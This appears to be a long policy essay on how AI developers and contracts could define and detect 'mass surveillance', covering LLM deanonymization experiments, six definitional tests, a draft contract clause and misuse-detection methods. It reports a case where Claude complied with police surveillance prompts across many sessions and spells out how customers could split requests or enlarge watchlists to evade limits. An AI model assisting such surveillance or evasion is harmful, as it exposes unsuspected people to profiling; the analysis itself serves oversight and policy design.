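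At that price an agency could process 100,000 phones, about as many as in a small city, for about $224,000. Running a thousand attempts at a time, it would finish in a little over a day. If the Swiss rates held, it would get about 44,000 names. About 2,300 of those would be wrong, and each wrongly named person would have a stranger's movements in their file. The rates are very uncertain because the sample was small, the error rate is based on a single mistake, and many countries lack a comparable buildings register. Real phone records are also noisier, but they reveal real habits, such as going to a sports club every week, and an agency could check its guesses against government records that the researchers did not have.

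### Naming people from what they write

Online comments, like location data, can reveal who someone is. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could name people from their comments on Hacker News, a technology forum. They chose 338 users who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, removed names, links and handles, and gave an agent a summary of what remained. The agent searched the web and correctly named 226 of the users. When it offered a name, it was right 90 per cent of the time. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

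People who link to their LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide, so these users were easier to find than most. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. The agent produced 11 names from 33 of these interviews. The researchers judged nine of the names correct, though they could not be certain.

The same team also tested matching in bulk, with 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When set so that 99 per cent of its matches were correct, their system found the right account for 45 per cent of the profiles. An older statistical method did so for 0.1 per cent. The system did much worse when people had revealed little. Another test split each Reddit user's film comments into two accounts. When set so that 90 per cent of its matches were correct, the system reconnected 3 per cent of the users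 who had mentioned only one film in both accounts, but 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

A model can also identify someone when nobody has asked it to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave models two ten-row tables, one with names or other identifiers and one without, that had one person in common. The user asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 linked the person's two records in 70 to 80 per cent of these tests, depending on the kind of clue, and GPT-5 in up to 25 per cent. Linking records in such small tables is far easier than searching a broker's file. The result still matters for OpenAI's amendment, because an analyst who asked about travel patterns and received a name could truthfully call the identification unintentional.

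A profile can also be intrusive without a name. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes agents that infer personal attributes from pseudonymous Reddit and Twitter accounts. Lermen and colleagues put the accuracy at 85 to 92 per cent. An official with such a profile can attach a name to it later.

### What "personal or identifiable information" covers

OpenAI's amendment extends its ban on tracking Americans to purchased "personal or identifiable information", but the published text does not define that phrase. Suppose a Pentagon office buys the file that contains the engineer's phone. The file has no names and the broker sells it as anonymised, so it is not identifiable on a narrow reading, but it is on a broad one because someone could work out the names with reasonable effort. The test in European data protection law is roughly the broad one, whether identification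 is reasonably likely by any available means.

The broad reading fits the words better. "Identifiable" describes what someone could do with the data, and after these experiments it is hard to deny that someone could identify a person from months of movements. The panel that advised ODNI said in 2022 that buyers could often identify people in such data by combining it with other purchased data. But a contract between two American parties need not follow European law, and the government could cite the industry's use of the word "anonymised".

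Even careful researchers use the word "anonymized" loosely. *Model-based clustering of compositional trajectories for the analysis of mobility data* (2026), a study of Italian phone users, calls its data "irreversibly anonymized" because the network operator had removed names, phone numbers, ages and similar details. Removing those details does not make movement records irreversibly anonymous. In one dataset of 1.5 million people, four places and times were enough to single out 95 per cent of them. The study protected its subjects better by having a company run the analysis in a secure environment, which limited who could use the data and how. The label "anonymized" does not describe those limits.

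"Anonymised" is therefore a poor boundary for a usage policy, but the broadest meaning of "identifiable" is not much better. The Reddit results suggest that identifiability is a matter of degree and depends on how much a person has revealed and what else the searcher can see. People in a file can also become identifiable years after it is sold, when a better model or another dataset appears. If the policy restricted every record that might someday identify someone, the office could not use a model to count cars on a motorway.

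The amendment's published sentences mention commercially acquired data but not public information, although Axios described the amendment as referring to both. Forum posts that an agency downloads for free are public but not commercially acquired. The ban on tracking probably still covers them, since the sentence introduces purchased data with the word "including", but a government lawyer could argue that the parties left public posts out on purpose.

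The other gap is in which actions the clause covers. Laperruque notes that the government reads "surveillance" as collection and not later use, and he asks whether the clause would cover a model that gives people a social score, as opposed to one that works out where they have been. Labelling the engineer a Muslim with certain friends may not count as "tracking" or "monitoring" her, although it is probably what she would mind most.

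A clause could avoid most of these arguments by regulating what the model produces. It could forbid the customer to use the model to name, locate or profile an individual person or device from bought or public data, "whether or not the data carries a name". The office could then count phones at a border crossing but could not ask where a particular phone is at night. If the model produced a name nobody had requested, the customer would have to delete it. Anthropic's public policy could use similar wording, because its exemption for "anonymised" analysis leaves customers to guess what counts as anonymised.

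### Uses that a blanket ban would stop

Such a clause suits a government customer, but many others have good reasons to combine records. For example, a shop that suspects a seller of praising the seller's own goods under false names can confirm this only by linking the reviews to an account. Ko and colleagues tested a case like this and found that a general instruction to protect privacy nearly stopped the models from making the link. With that instruction, GPT-5 still completed most tasks in which the user named a suspect, but Claude 4.5's completion rate fell from 99 to 45 per cent. A bank or shop needs a narrower rule that lets it investigate its own accounts for fraud but not compile files on customers' private lives.

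Disease tracking is easier to accommodate. Health officials want to know how many people travel between two districts, but rarely need to know who they are. A policy can allow results about groups and set a minimum group size that rules out queries about a single household. Contact tracing requires data about individuals, but health workers can usually ask for their consent.

Journalists and sanctions researchers are harder to fit into a general rule, because they often set out to name someone who would rather stay hidden. A researcher might use property registers, shipping records and a relative's holiday photographs to connect a shell company to a sanctioned official. Reporters have identified people in brokers' files to prove that the files were not anonymous. An agency would use the same techniques on the engineer. The main difference is that a newspaper cannot arrest her or put her on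 a watch list. That justifies a stricter rule for governments than for the press, though a developer should still forbid anyone from using the techniques for stalking.

A government agency that enforces sanctions also needs some freedom to use the model. The limit suggested earlier for foreigners abroad would leave it enough, since the agency could still use the model on a foreign official it had individually selected.

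The Pentagon also has a defensive reason to identify people in commercial data. Foreign intelligence services can buy the same data and look for phones that stay overnight at a missile base, so the military needs to know which of its own people are exposed. It can test this with the phones of service members who have agreed to take part.

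## Which definition of mass surveillance holds up best?

A developer that wants to ban mass surveillance can define it in at least six ways. Five come from contracts, usage policies and commentators. The sixth, the findings test at the end of the list, is a new draft that no developer or government has adopted.

1. The unlawfulness test bans whatever surveillance the law already forbids.
2. The intent test bans intentional surveillance of U.S. persons, as OpenAI's amended contract does.
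3. The statute test bans collection that no statute authorises. It allows collection under Section 702 and bans collection that rests only on Executive Order 12333.
4. The covert acquisition test, which Benjamin Wittes proposed, bans the use of a model to acquire bulk data on Americans secretly and without legal process.
5. The consent test bans tracking people without their consent, including by analysing stored data. Anthropic's public policy takes this approach.
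6. The findings test bans findings about identifiable people that a model draws from the records of many unsuspected people, unless a court has issued an order for the individual. The source of the data makes no difference.

The Pentagon already uses the unlawfulness test. In May 2026 it announced deals with eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, to run their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. The test is easy to write, but it does not restrict the legal surveillance that worries developers such as Anthropic.

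### Wittes's proposal

Wittes, the editor in chief of Lawfare, supported Anthropic's lawsuit but thought the company's limit on surveillance needed work. Wittes (2026) argues in *The Situation* that "mass surveillance" is not a term of art in American law and covers both legal and illegal conduct. Cameras outside the Pentagon that compare every visitor's face with those of known terrorists are a legal form of mass surveillance. He knows of no law against filming road traffic from satellites or aircraft either. But targeting Americans' communications in bulk without individual warrants would be "wildly illegal". A company that says only that it opposes mass surveillance doesn't make clear which of these it would refuse to help with.

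He then considers borrowing a category from existing law. Prohibiting only unlawful surveillance would be redundant, because the Pentagon was asking only for lawful uses. He finds it more appealing to test whether a statute authorises the programme. Congress has repeatedly approved Section 702, under which agencies must select each target and may not target Americans or anyone in the United States. A company could say it helps only with programmes that elected lawmakers have examined and authorised.

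Wittes calls this clever but rejects it. The rules under Executive Order 12333 generally restrict collection against Americans too, so the contrast with Section 702 is smaller than it seems. FISA also mostly covers communications, but an agency can watch people through their purchases, bank transactions or faces. He points out that a giant DNA database of Americans overseas would be "horribly intrusive" without violating Section 702.

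His own definition of "surveillance" covers acquiring data but not analyzing it. He writes that Claude has no exclusionary rule, the doctrine that keeps illegally obtained evidence out of criminal trials. A company can refuse to help gather certain data without refusing to let its model analyze that data later. He thinks Anthropic should keep Claude out of spying on Americans but should not try to regulate how the government handles data it lawfully holds. A ban on analysis might also stop work that few people object to, such as studying vaccination patterns or finding out where Americans live in an area the military may bomb.

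Wittes would also restrict the ban to covert surveillance. He would presume that the ban doesn't apply if the government acknowledges the collection, conducts it openly, and has a purpose other than intelligence, law enforcement or defence. That presumption would protect disease tracking and economic statistics. In exchange, he would extend the ban to every kind of data, even if it was acquired legally. His ban would cover using Claude for covert intelligence gathering, without a warrant "or some other legal process", aimed at collecting bulk data on a large number of Americans.

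This definition has practical advantages. A contracting officer can usually tell whether someone wants a model to break into an airline's servers and copy the passenger lists. Nearly everything else a language model does is analysis, which would not need review. But the term "legal process" is loose. The FBI can demand some records with a letter that no judge has seen, and such a letter might qualify.

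Wittes admits that his version would probably not stop immigration officers from using Claude to find migrants. He argues that Anthropic should not sell to them for that purpose. Choosing customers is simpler than supervising them, but the developer has to turn away the whole agency, and Anthropic wanted to keep working with the Pentagon.

### The trouble with exempting analysis

The best objection to Wittes is that he leaves out analysis, the stage of surveillance where AI adds the most. An agency needs only a purchase order to buy a data broker's file. Investigators used to have to work out people's names, homes and friendships from the file, but a model can now do this in minutes per person. Under Wittes's proposal, a Pentagon employee could secretly buy the file and have Claude analyze it, because Claude would have taken no part in acquiring it.

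Anthropic refused something close to this. The Spokesman-Review, citing the New York Times, reported that Anthropic agreed to let the NSA use its technology on classified material collected under FISA, but balked at its use to collect and analyze commercial bulk data on Americans. If this is right, the company's real position was closest to the statute test, extended to cover purchased records as well as communications, and analysis as well as collection.

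A German ruling provides the strongest legal support for the objection. In *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court struck down two state laws that let police link separate databases and analyse them with software. Police in Hesse were using such software thousands of times a year. The police already held the data, but the court ruled that automated analysis interferes with the rights of everyone whose data the software processes. It can also be more intrusive than the original collection, because it generates new information about people. The laws allowed police to build comprehensive profiles "with just one click", and a software error could bring innocent people under suspicion.

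The court allows police to use intrusive automated analysis when there is an identifiable danger to something as important as a person's life or liberty. They need less justification if officers could realistically have learned the same things by hand, only more slowly. That condition addresses Amodei's concern about labour, but a lot depends on what "realistically" means, since a large enough police force could do almost anything by hand. German constitutional law doesn't bind US agencies, but the court's reasoning is a good answer to the claim that what a government does with its own files is an internal matter.

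*The Battle Over AI Warfare and Surveillance*, from the foreign policy think tank CEPA, defends the American system by arguing that analysis stays "restrictive" even where the rules permit broad collection. If that were generally true, Wittes's exemption would do little harm. It is partly true of the FBI, whose agents must justify each search for an American in Section 702 data, but much less true of purchased data, which agencies can analyse without a warrant.

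### Eight test cases

The table applies the six tests to eight ways a government agency could use a model. It assumes that no court has issued an order for any individual, that the foreign target's mail and the scanned traffic were collected under Section 702, and that the protest and the mosque are in the United States. The last column is a judgement that some readers will disagree with.

| Use of the model | Unlaw­fulness | Intent | Statute | Covert acquisition | Consent | Findings | Better answer |
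|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a foreign target's mail, which includes an American's messages | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Bans | Allows | Allow |
| Searching stored data for an American | Allows | Unclear | Allows | Allows | Bans | Bans | Allow with court approval |
| Ranking everyone whom purchased location data places at a protest | Unclear | Bans | Allows | Allows | Bans | Bans | Ban |
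| Asking once who attended a mosque and booked a trip | Unclear | Unclear | Allows | Allows | Bans | Bans | Ban |
| Scanning traffic and discarding whatever does not match | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Bans | Bans | Allow |
| Writing code for a surveillance database | Allows | Unclear | Allows | Allows | Bans | Allows | Depends on the database |
| Counting disease cases | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allow |
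| Matching faces at a military gate against a watchlist | Allows | Bans | Allows | Allows | Bans | Bans | Allow |

Summarising the chemicals broker's email is ordinary foreign intelligence work, and only the consent test bans it, because the broker never agreed. The consent test also bans the traffic filter, because it monitors the targets' communications without their agreement. Read literally, the findings test wrongly bans the filter too, because it forbids picking one person's messages out of the traffic of millions, even though the filter leaves no new information about anyone else.

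The unlawfulness test allows the agent to search the stored data for the Ohio engineer because the FISA court considers such searches lawful, although a judge in Brooklyn disagrees. The statute test and Wittes's test also allow the search because the agency has already collected the data. The agent is deliberately looking for an American, but the intent test bans this only if searching stored data counts as "surveillance", which nobody has defined.

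The protest is the most useful case for comparing the tests. Suppose a broker's file places 6,000 phones at a march in Columbus, and the model ranks their owners by how often they protest and whom they travel with. The statute test and Wittes's test both permit this because the model has collected nothing. The unlawfulness test gives no clear answer. As Criminal Legal News notes, neither *Carpenter* nor *Chatrie* decided whether the government may buy location records without a warrant. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts federal files on people's First Amendment activities, but exempts authorised law enforcement.

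The intent test handles the march better, because the analyst sets out to rank a crowd that obviously consists mostly of Americans. Anthropic's policy also prohibits scoring people on their trustworthiness or social behaviour without notification or consent, which could apply here. OpenAI lists "social credit" among its red lines, but only as an example of high-stakes automated decisions, so an official who reads the ranking before acting could say that a human made the decision.

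The mosque question needs only one request, so it is unclear whether the intent test bans it, because "tracking" might have to continue for some time. That distinction would hardly matter to the people whose names come back. The findings test bans the question because the model picks individuals out of the records of thousands of people whom nobody suspects.

Most of the tests cover only what a model does with data, so they don't cover a model that writes surveillance code without handling any data. An agency could use Claude for a month to build a system that then ranks protesters for ten years without Claude. Anthropic's policy covers this case by banning the building of surveillance tools. But a ban on all such code would be too broad, because it would include systems that store court-ordered wiretaps or log improper searches.

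Every test allows disease counts, but for different reasons. Wittes allows them because the government is open about them, while the findings test allows them because no individual appears in the result. The second reason is better. A health department could quietly count flu cases and harm hardly anyone, but being open about publishing its patients' names would not prevent harm to many of them.

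The intent test bans too much at the military gate, because the cameras are used deliberately to monitor visitors, who are mostly American. Anthropic's policy names facial recognition. Visitors who walk past a warning sign have arguably consented, but people on the public pavement have not. The statute test probably allows the cameras, because Congress has given the defence secretary a general power to protect the department's buildings and grounds.

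Wittes's test allows all eight uses, partly because most of them involve analysis. It would still prohibit an AI agent from stealing the airline's passenger lists. But most people would call the protest ranking mass surveillance, and a developer that allowed it would struggle to claim it had kept its promise. The findings test does best on the stored data, march and mosque cases, but it needs exceptions for filters and gates, and a rule about tools.

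### What "mass" should measure

"Mass" could refer to the number of people in a dataset, the number a search singles out, or their share of some population. The same search can be very large by one of these measures and small by another. The Google database that police used in *Chatrie* covered hundreds of millions of users, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). Police first received data on 19 accounts, then more on nine of them, and finally three names, according to Brown's *The Supreme Court Case That Could Reshape How Digital Evidence Is Built* (2026).

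Counting everyone in the dataset fits the German court's view that analysis affects all of them, but it would also classify a clerk's search for one soldier's pay record as mass surveillance. Counting only the people singled out avoids that problem but misses the mosque question, which might return only six names after the model has examined a million people's movements. Measuring the count as a share of the population would help small communities, since 400 marchers are a fifth of a town of 2,000. However, the agency could choose which population to use, so it could treat a mosque's 900 members as less than 0.001 per cent of the country rather than as the whole congregation.

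The Supreme Court declined to draw similar numerical lines. The government argued that two hours of location data were too little to count as a search, but the majority refused to ask whether police conduct "goes too far". It also refused to let the protection depend on how many Google users had switched on the location feature, asking in effect whether 50 or 75 per cent would be enough. The Court was deciding what counts as a search, not what counts as mass surveillance, but a drafter who had to pick a number would face the same difficulty.

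Any numerical threshold would also be easy to evade. If a contract set it at 10,000 people, an office with 60,000 phones to analyse could split them into seven requests, divide them among seven offices, or have the broker sell the file county by county. It could also count households instead of people. The contract could require the customer to add related requests together, but someone would have to decide which requests were related and keep count across offices that may not share records. Even an honest office might read the threshold as permission to profile 9,999 people.

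A threshold can also exclude the cases that matter most. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) gives an example from the annual defence law for 2026, which requires the Pentagon to assess its "major" AI systems, but only those with at least 500 users a year count as major. Some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. Similarly, a clause that covered only surveillance of 10,000 or more people would exclude a secret file on all 100 senators.

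A better test is whether the agency individually selected a person before the model went through that person's records. Nobody individually selected the people in a data broker's file, whether it covers 500 phones or 12 million. A clause that uses this test doesn't need the word "mass".

A minimum group size is still useful for statistics, but it needs to be applied carefully. An analyst who asks how many people on a street attended a march, then asks again with one house left out, can subtract to find out how many people in that house attended.

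### Two bills with similar wording

Two senators have proposed rules close to the findings test. One is Senator Elissa Slotkin, whose bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to monitor, track, profile or target anyone in the country without an "individualized, articulable legal basis", whether the data was purchased or came from elsewhere. The bill does not require a judge's approval, so an agency lawyer could supply the legal basis. The Pentagon insists that it already complies with the bill's limits, according to Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill to limit*. If so, a developer could ask for the same wording in a contract, and the Pentagon would have to change little.

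U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would bar the Pentagon from using AI to match a person's identity across datasets, map their routines or associations, give them a risk score, or keep a dossier on them. Its terms are unusually concrete. For example, it defines "pattern-of-life analysis" as using data over time to infer someone's habits, movements, associations or routines.

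The details of the Gillibrand bill are less satisfactory. It protects only a U.S. person who is also in the United States, which leaves out both the German student in Ohio and the American in Berlin. The last item, on selecting people for investigation, ends with an exception for activity that federal law expressly authorises. Because of its position, the exception seems to apply only to that item. If so, even a FISA court order would not let the Pentagon use AI to map a suspected spy's contacts, unless one of the bill's other exceptions applied. One of those covers "force protection", meaning the safety of troops and bases, against a specific and credible threat. The word "specific" matters because in the 2000s a Pentagon database of threats to bases came to include reports on antiwar protests.

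Neither wording is close to becoming law. The Senate Armed Services Committee took most of its AI provisions from another bill, by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which is less specific about domestic surveillance (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

### A model clause

The draft below applies the findings test to a government customer and adds the missing exceptions. No company or agency has used it, and a lawyer would have to adapt it to the rest of a contract.

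> **Draft clause**
>
> 1. **Rule.** The customer must not use the model to produce a finding about an identifiable protected person from pooled records, unless a court has issued an order for that person. The rule applies to intercepted, purchased, shared and public records.
> 2. **Protected person** means anyone in the United States, and any U.S. person elsewhere. The customer must presume that someone is protected until it has specific evidence to the contrary.
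> 3. **Pooled records** means any set of records except those of one target whom the customer selected individually, for written reasons, before the search. A target's records include their messages with other people.
> 4. **Finding** means a name, location, association, personal trait, score, rank or summary that the model attaches to a person, account or device, even if no human reads it.
> 5. **Identifiable** means that the customer could work out who the person is with data and tools reasonably available to it.
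> 6. **Single and divided requests.** One request can breach the rule. The customer must not divide a request, or go through many targets' records in turn, to avoid the rule.
> 7. **Tools.** The customer must not use the model to build or improve a system whose main purpose is to produce findings that this clause forbids.
> 8. **Fault.** The customer breaches this clause if it acts knowingly or recklessly. It must delete any forbidden finding that the model produces by accident.
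> 9. **Exceptions.** The rule does not apply if:
>    - the person has specifically agreed, which requires more than accepting an app's general terms;
>    - the model compares people entering a secure site, or messages crossing a network, with a list of individually selected people or accounts, and the system keeps nothing about anyone who does not match;
>    - the model reports only totals for groups of at least 20 people, and the customer does not combine totals to learn about an individual;
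>    - the customer is locating protected people's data only to delete it, count it or audit its own searches;
>    - the customer is defending its own network, and the finding concerns only an account or device involved in an attack;
>    - the customer uses records for the administrative purpose for which the person supplied them, or uses published information about someone's public role;
>    - the customer has written down specific facts that show an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and applies for a court order within seven days.
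> 10. **Examples.** The customer breaches the clause if it ranks the people at a march from purchased phone records, or asks which members of a mosque have booked flights. It does not breach the clause if it summarises one foreign target's email, counts flu cases by county, or estimates how many Americans live near a planned airstrike.

Without the exception for administrative records, a military doctor could not ask the model to summarise a patient's file, because the file comes from a database of many patients. The German court applies a similar principle, generally letting police reuse data more freely for the purpose they collected it for. The exception for public roles lets an analyst ask the model who governs Ohio.

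### Where the clause still goes wrong

The clause works badly for the Ohio engineer if she is a victim of the hackers, because no court currently approves such searches without probable cause. Unless lives are at risk, the agent cannot use the model to find out what the hackers sent her. The oversight board's 2023 majority proposed a suitable kind of court approval, but Congress has not created it. In the meantime, a developer could accept written approval from a senior lawyer outside the investigation, but that would mean trusting the agency to check itself.

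It also fails when investigators don't know whom they are looking for. The police in *Chatrie* had a warrant, but it could not name the robber, so the clause would forbid them to use a model on the results. That seems wrong for a robbery, and more so for a murder. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected in a concurring opinion that no judicial officer had supervised the steps police took to narrow their list. A developer could accept a warrant limited to one crime, place and short period if a judge approves each step. But at many protests someone breaks a window, and the police could then seek such a warrant covering everyone who was nearby.

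The clause still allows some intrusive uses. An agency can learn a great deal about the cousin in Ohio from the broker's mailbox, because the clause treats their correspondence as part of the broker's records. Excluding that correspondence would stop ordinary intelligence work, though the agency could at least mask the cousin's name. The model may also report which neighbourhoods send the most people to anti-government marches, as long as each group is large enough. Police could then watch those neighbourhoods more closely without a list of names.

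The exception for gates depends on the watchlist. If an agency put two million people on it, few of them would really be "individually selected", and the camera would identify many passers-by. A customer that wanted to get around the clause would probably start by expanding the watchlist.

### Fixed rules or a broad standard

The clause is long because it consists mostly of fixed rules. A broad standard, such as a ban on "mass surveillance" or Slotkin's requirement of an individual legal basis, needs only a sentence. An officer can apply fixed rules without calling the developer, but a determined customer can see where the gaps are, and the rules may not fit techniques that nobody foresaw when the parties signed.

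A standard can cover new techniques, but its meaning depends on who applies it. Federal law defines torture partly as an act intended to cause "severe" pain. In 2002, Justice Department lawyers secretly advised that physical pain qualified only if it was comparable to the pain of organ failure or death. Lawyers for the government thus gave a very narrow meaning to a broad word that was meant to restrain the government, and they could do the same to "mass".

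Fixed rules are therefore the better choice for an intelligence agency, which interprets its obligations in secret. A standard works reasonably well for commercial customers, such as a reporter or a shop, because they can explain what they are doing and the developer can judge each case. A government contract could still include a statement of purpose to guide doubtful cases, for example that the model must not give the customer knowledge about individuals that it would otherwise need a court order, or an impractical amount of labour, to obtain.

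Rules about AI also go out of date. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed laws on autonomous weapons should expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to review them. A developer could ask for a similar review of the definitions in its contract, but should not let them expire automatically. If the definitions lapsed while the permission for "all lawful purposes" stayed in force, the customer would gain by refusing to renew them. The old definitions should apply until both sides agree on new ones.

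## Can a developer detect a breach?

A developer can often detect surveillance in its own consumer app, where it holds both the conversations and the account details. It can detect very little on a classified network, and nothing once a customer has downloaded the model. Whether a government customer has breached a ban also tends to depend on facts that seldom appear in a conversation, such as whether the agency has a court order.

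### What a developer sees in each setting

The table gives the usual position, though contracts vary, especially for resellers and large customers.

| Setting | What the developer can see | Possible signs of surveillance | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Conversations, uploaded files, account and payment details | Dossiers on named people, batches of posts to score, odd log-in locations | What the user does with the answers |
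| Programming interface | Requests and answers, for as long as it keeps them | Thousands of requests built on one template | The customer's own users and databases |
| Cloud reseller | Sometimes only total use | Sudden growth in volume | Content, and often the final customer |
| Zero-retention customer | Each request as it passes | A single flagrant request | Patterns over weeks |
| Classified network | Usually nothing, unless the contract allows its staff or classifiers inside | Whatever cleared staff notice | Nearly everything else |
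| Downloaded weights | Nothing | Press reports | Everything |

A programming interface lets a customer's software send requests to the model without anyone typing them. The developer sees those requests but not the database they came from. Under a zero-retention agreement, the developer promises not to store a customer's requests or the model's answers. It can still run a classifier on each request, but it cannot look back over a month of them for a pattern. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it on a private machine, where the developer does not see the requests.

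Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit in April 2026 that it had no visibility into Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it, and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). That statement helped its defence against the charge of sabotage, but without visibility the company could not check whether the Pentagon was complying with Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance.

### Methods of detection

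A classifier first scores each exchange for how likely it is to break a given rule, and the developer blocks or reviews those above a chosen threshold. Checking answers as well as requests helps, because a vague question can produce a detailed file on someone.

Account-level review covers everything one customer has done over weeks or months, so it can show a pattern that a single request doesn't. A request to translate one post is weak evidence of surveillance, but five hundred such requests are good evidence if all the posts are by exiled activists and each request is followed by a question about where the writer lives. Anthropic used automated safeguards and human investigators to find the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

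A developer can also study usage without reading individual conversations. A model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out names, and software groups similar descriptions. Staff see only groups big enough to hide any one user. This could reveal, for example, that many more customers had begun asking for political scores of social media accounts. But the minimum group size also hides operations with few users, and one person with a model can now run a large surveillance project.

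Vetting customers before the sale is most important when the developer will see little of how they use the model afterwards. The developer can ask an agency what data it holds, who will use the model and who inspects their work. Developer staff with security clearances can then watch some of the work on site, but they will see only the projects the customer brings to them.

### Why most alarms are false

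Violations are rare, so even an accurate classifier will flag mostly innocent conversations. Suppose a developer handles 10 million conversations a month, and 100 of them break its surveillance rules. Its classifier catches 99 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent conversations. These figures are invented, and a real classifier would probably do worse.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
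|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Innocent conversations | About 10,000 | About 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Only about one alarm in 102 is real. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take about 840 hours, which is roughly the work of five full-time reviewers. A large developer can afford that, but it can't let the software ban people automatically, because that would punish about a hundred innocent users for every guilty one.

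Counting alarms by account makes violators much easier to detect. Suppose the conversations come from 500,000 accounts, with 20 from each, and five of those accounts produced all 100 violations. If false alarms occur at random, an innocent account has about a one in a million chance of getting three or more, so the developer would expect fewer than one such account. All five violators would almost certainly get at least three alarms.

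The classifier will keep flagging the same innocent accounts, though, because some customers, such as a reporter who traces shell companies or a bank's fraud team, do work that resembles surveillance every day. A reviewer therefore needs to know who the customer is as well as what the customer typed.

The 99 per cent rate is the less realistic of the two because it holds only if violations are visible in the text, and for many kinds of surveillance they aren't.

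### What Anthropic and OpenAI have caught

The best public evidence on detection comes from developers' reports on accounts they have banned. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) has a chapter on surveillance operations that the company disrupted between January and July.

The largest case was in Mali. A single subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to design and write a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It gathers call records, texts and voice calls, recognises people by voice when they change SIM cards, and writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant dropped the warrant requirement from the part that writes the dossiers. Anthropic banned the account, which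 ended Claude's part in the engineering. The system still works because the intelligence service runs it on its own machines with a different model.

Anthropic caught the commercial platform aimed at Iran and the Persian Gulf earlier, at the pilot stage. It traced the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor, or to someone acting for it. The user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each writer's location, demographic group and political leaning, with a confidence rating. After banning the user, Anthropic shared identifying details with groups that track surveillance companies.

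A third case involved Chinese municipal police and state security. A cyber police unit was responsible for some of the database queries and daily reports mentioned earlier. A local security bureau wrote a staff manual on using AI, which included a prompt for making Claude act as an intelligence analyst for the state. Anthropic banned these accounts too, but conceded that in one of the cases Claude had complied "across many sessions without intervention".

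Anthropic seldom explains how it noticed a case, though in the chapter on influence operations it reports finding a Kenyan propaganda campaign after a tip from OpenAI. Without more such explanations, outsiders can't tell how much the classifiers contribute, and nobody can count the operations that both companies missed.

OpenAI has banned similar users. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes one who wanted promotional material for a "probe" that would scan six social networks for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. Another, probably connected to a Chinese government body, asked for a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn when "high-risk" Uyghur-related people travelled. Neither asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm whether any agency used either tool. OpenAI's *“Tech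 and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company banned another group of accounts, probably Chinese, that had sought help designing social media monitoring systems.

Some users revealed their activities in the documents they asked a model to edit. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT edit status reports on "cyber special operations". The reports described a campaign against critics at home and abroad, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Other ChatGPT accounts in the same publication posed as a Hong Kong consultancy and sought information about Americans. They wrote in the simplified characters used in mainland China, mostly during mainland business hours.

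These cases show that detection can work on ordinary accounts, but they are weak evidence that it would work on a government customer with a contract. Many of the users were in countries the companies don't serve and had to disguise their location, which is a warning sign. A Pentagon analyst would log in openly, from the expected place and at the expected hours. Requests that sounded like intelligence work would not stand out, because that would be the analyst's job.

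### Requests that look innocent

A developer often can't detect a breach from a single request because the request's purpose lies outside the conversation. Anthropic found this with a Russian buyer of military and civilian goods, whose price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches seemed "individually mundane". A programmer working on surveillance software may likewise ask a model to merge two tables by phone number or make a required form field optional. A delivery company might want either change, but if the field holds a warrant number, making it optional removes a legal safeguard.

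Analysis is no easier to judge. To apply the findings test to a list of names, a developer would have to know where the records came from, whether the agency selected those people individually, and whether a court approved it. A classifier would have to guess at this information, which only the customer has.

A contract could make breaches easier to detect by requiring the customer's software to label each request with its legal authority, the source of the data and whether it concerns one selected target. The classifier could then look for contradictions. If the label listed one foreign target but the records described 6,000 phones in Columbus, a reviewer would have good reason to ask questions. An agency could still enter a false label, but the official's false statement would be useful evidence of fault later. The added work seems modest, since analysts already write down their grounds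 for each Section 702 target.

### How Microsoft learned of a breach

Microsoft expressly banned mass surveillance of civilians, but it needed a newspaper's reporting to know where to look for a breach. In May 2025, after complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft (2025) reported that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken the company's terms. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

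On 6 August 2025, the Guardian reported in a joint investigation with the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store intercepted phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) summarises the investigation. The storage reportedly began in 2022, and by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data. The unit reportedly wanted to be able to analyse millions of calls a day.

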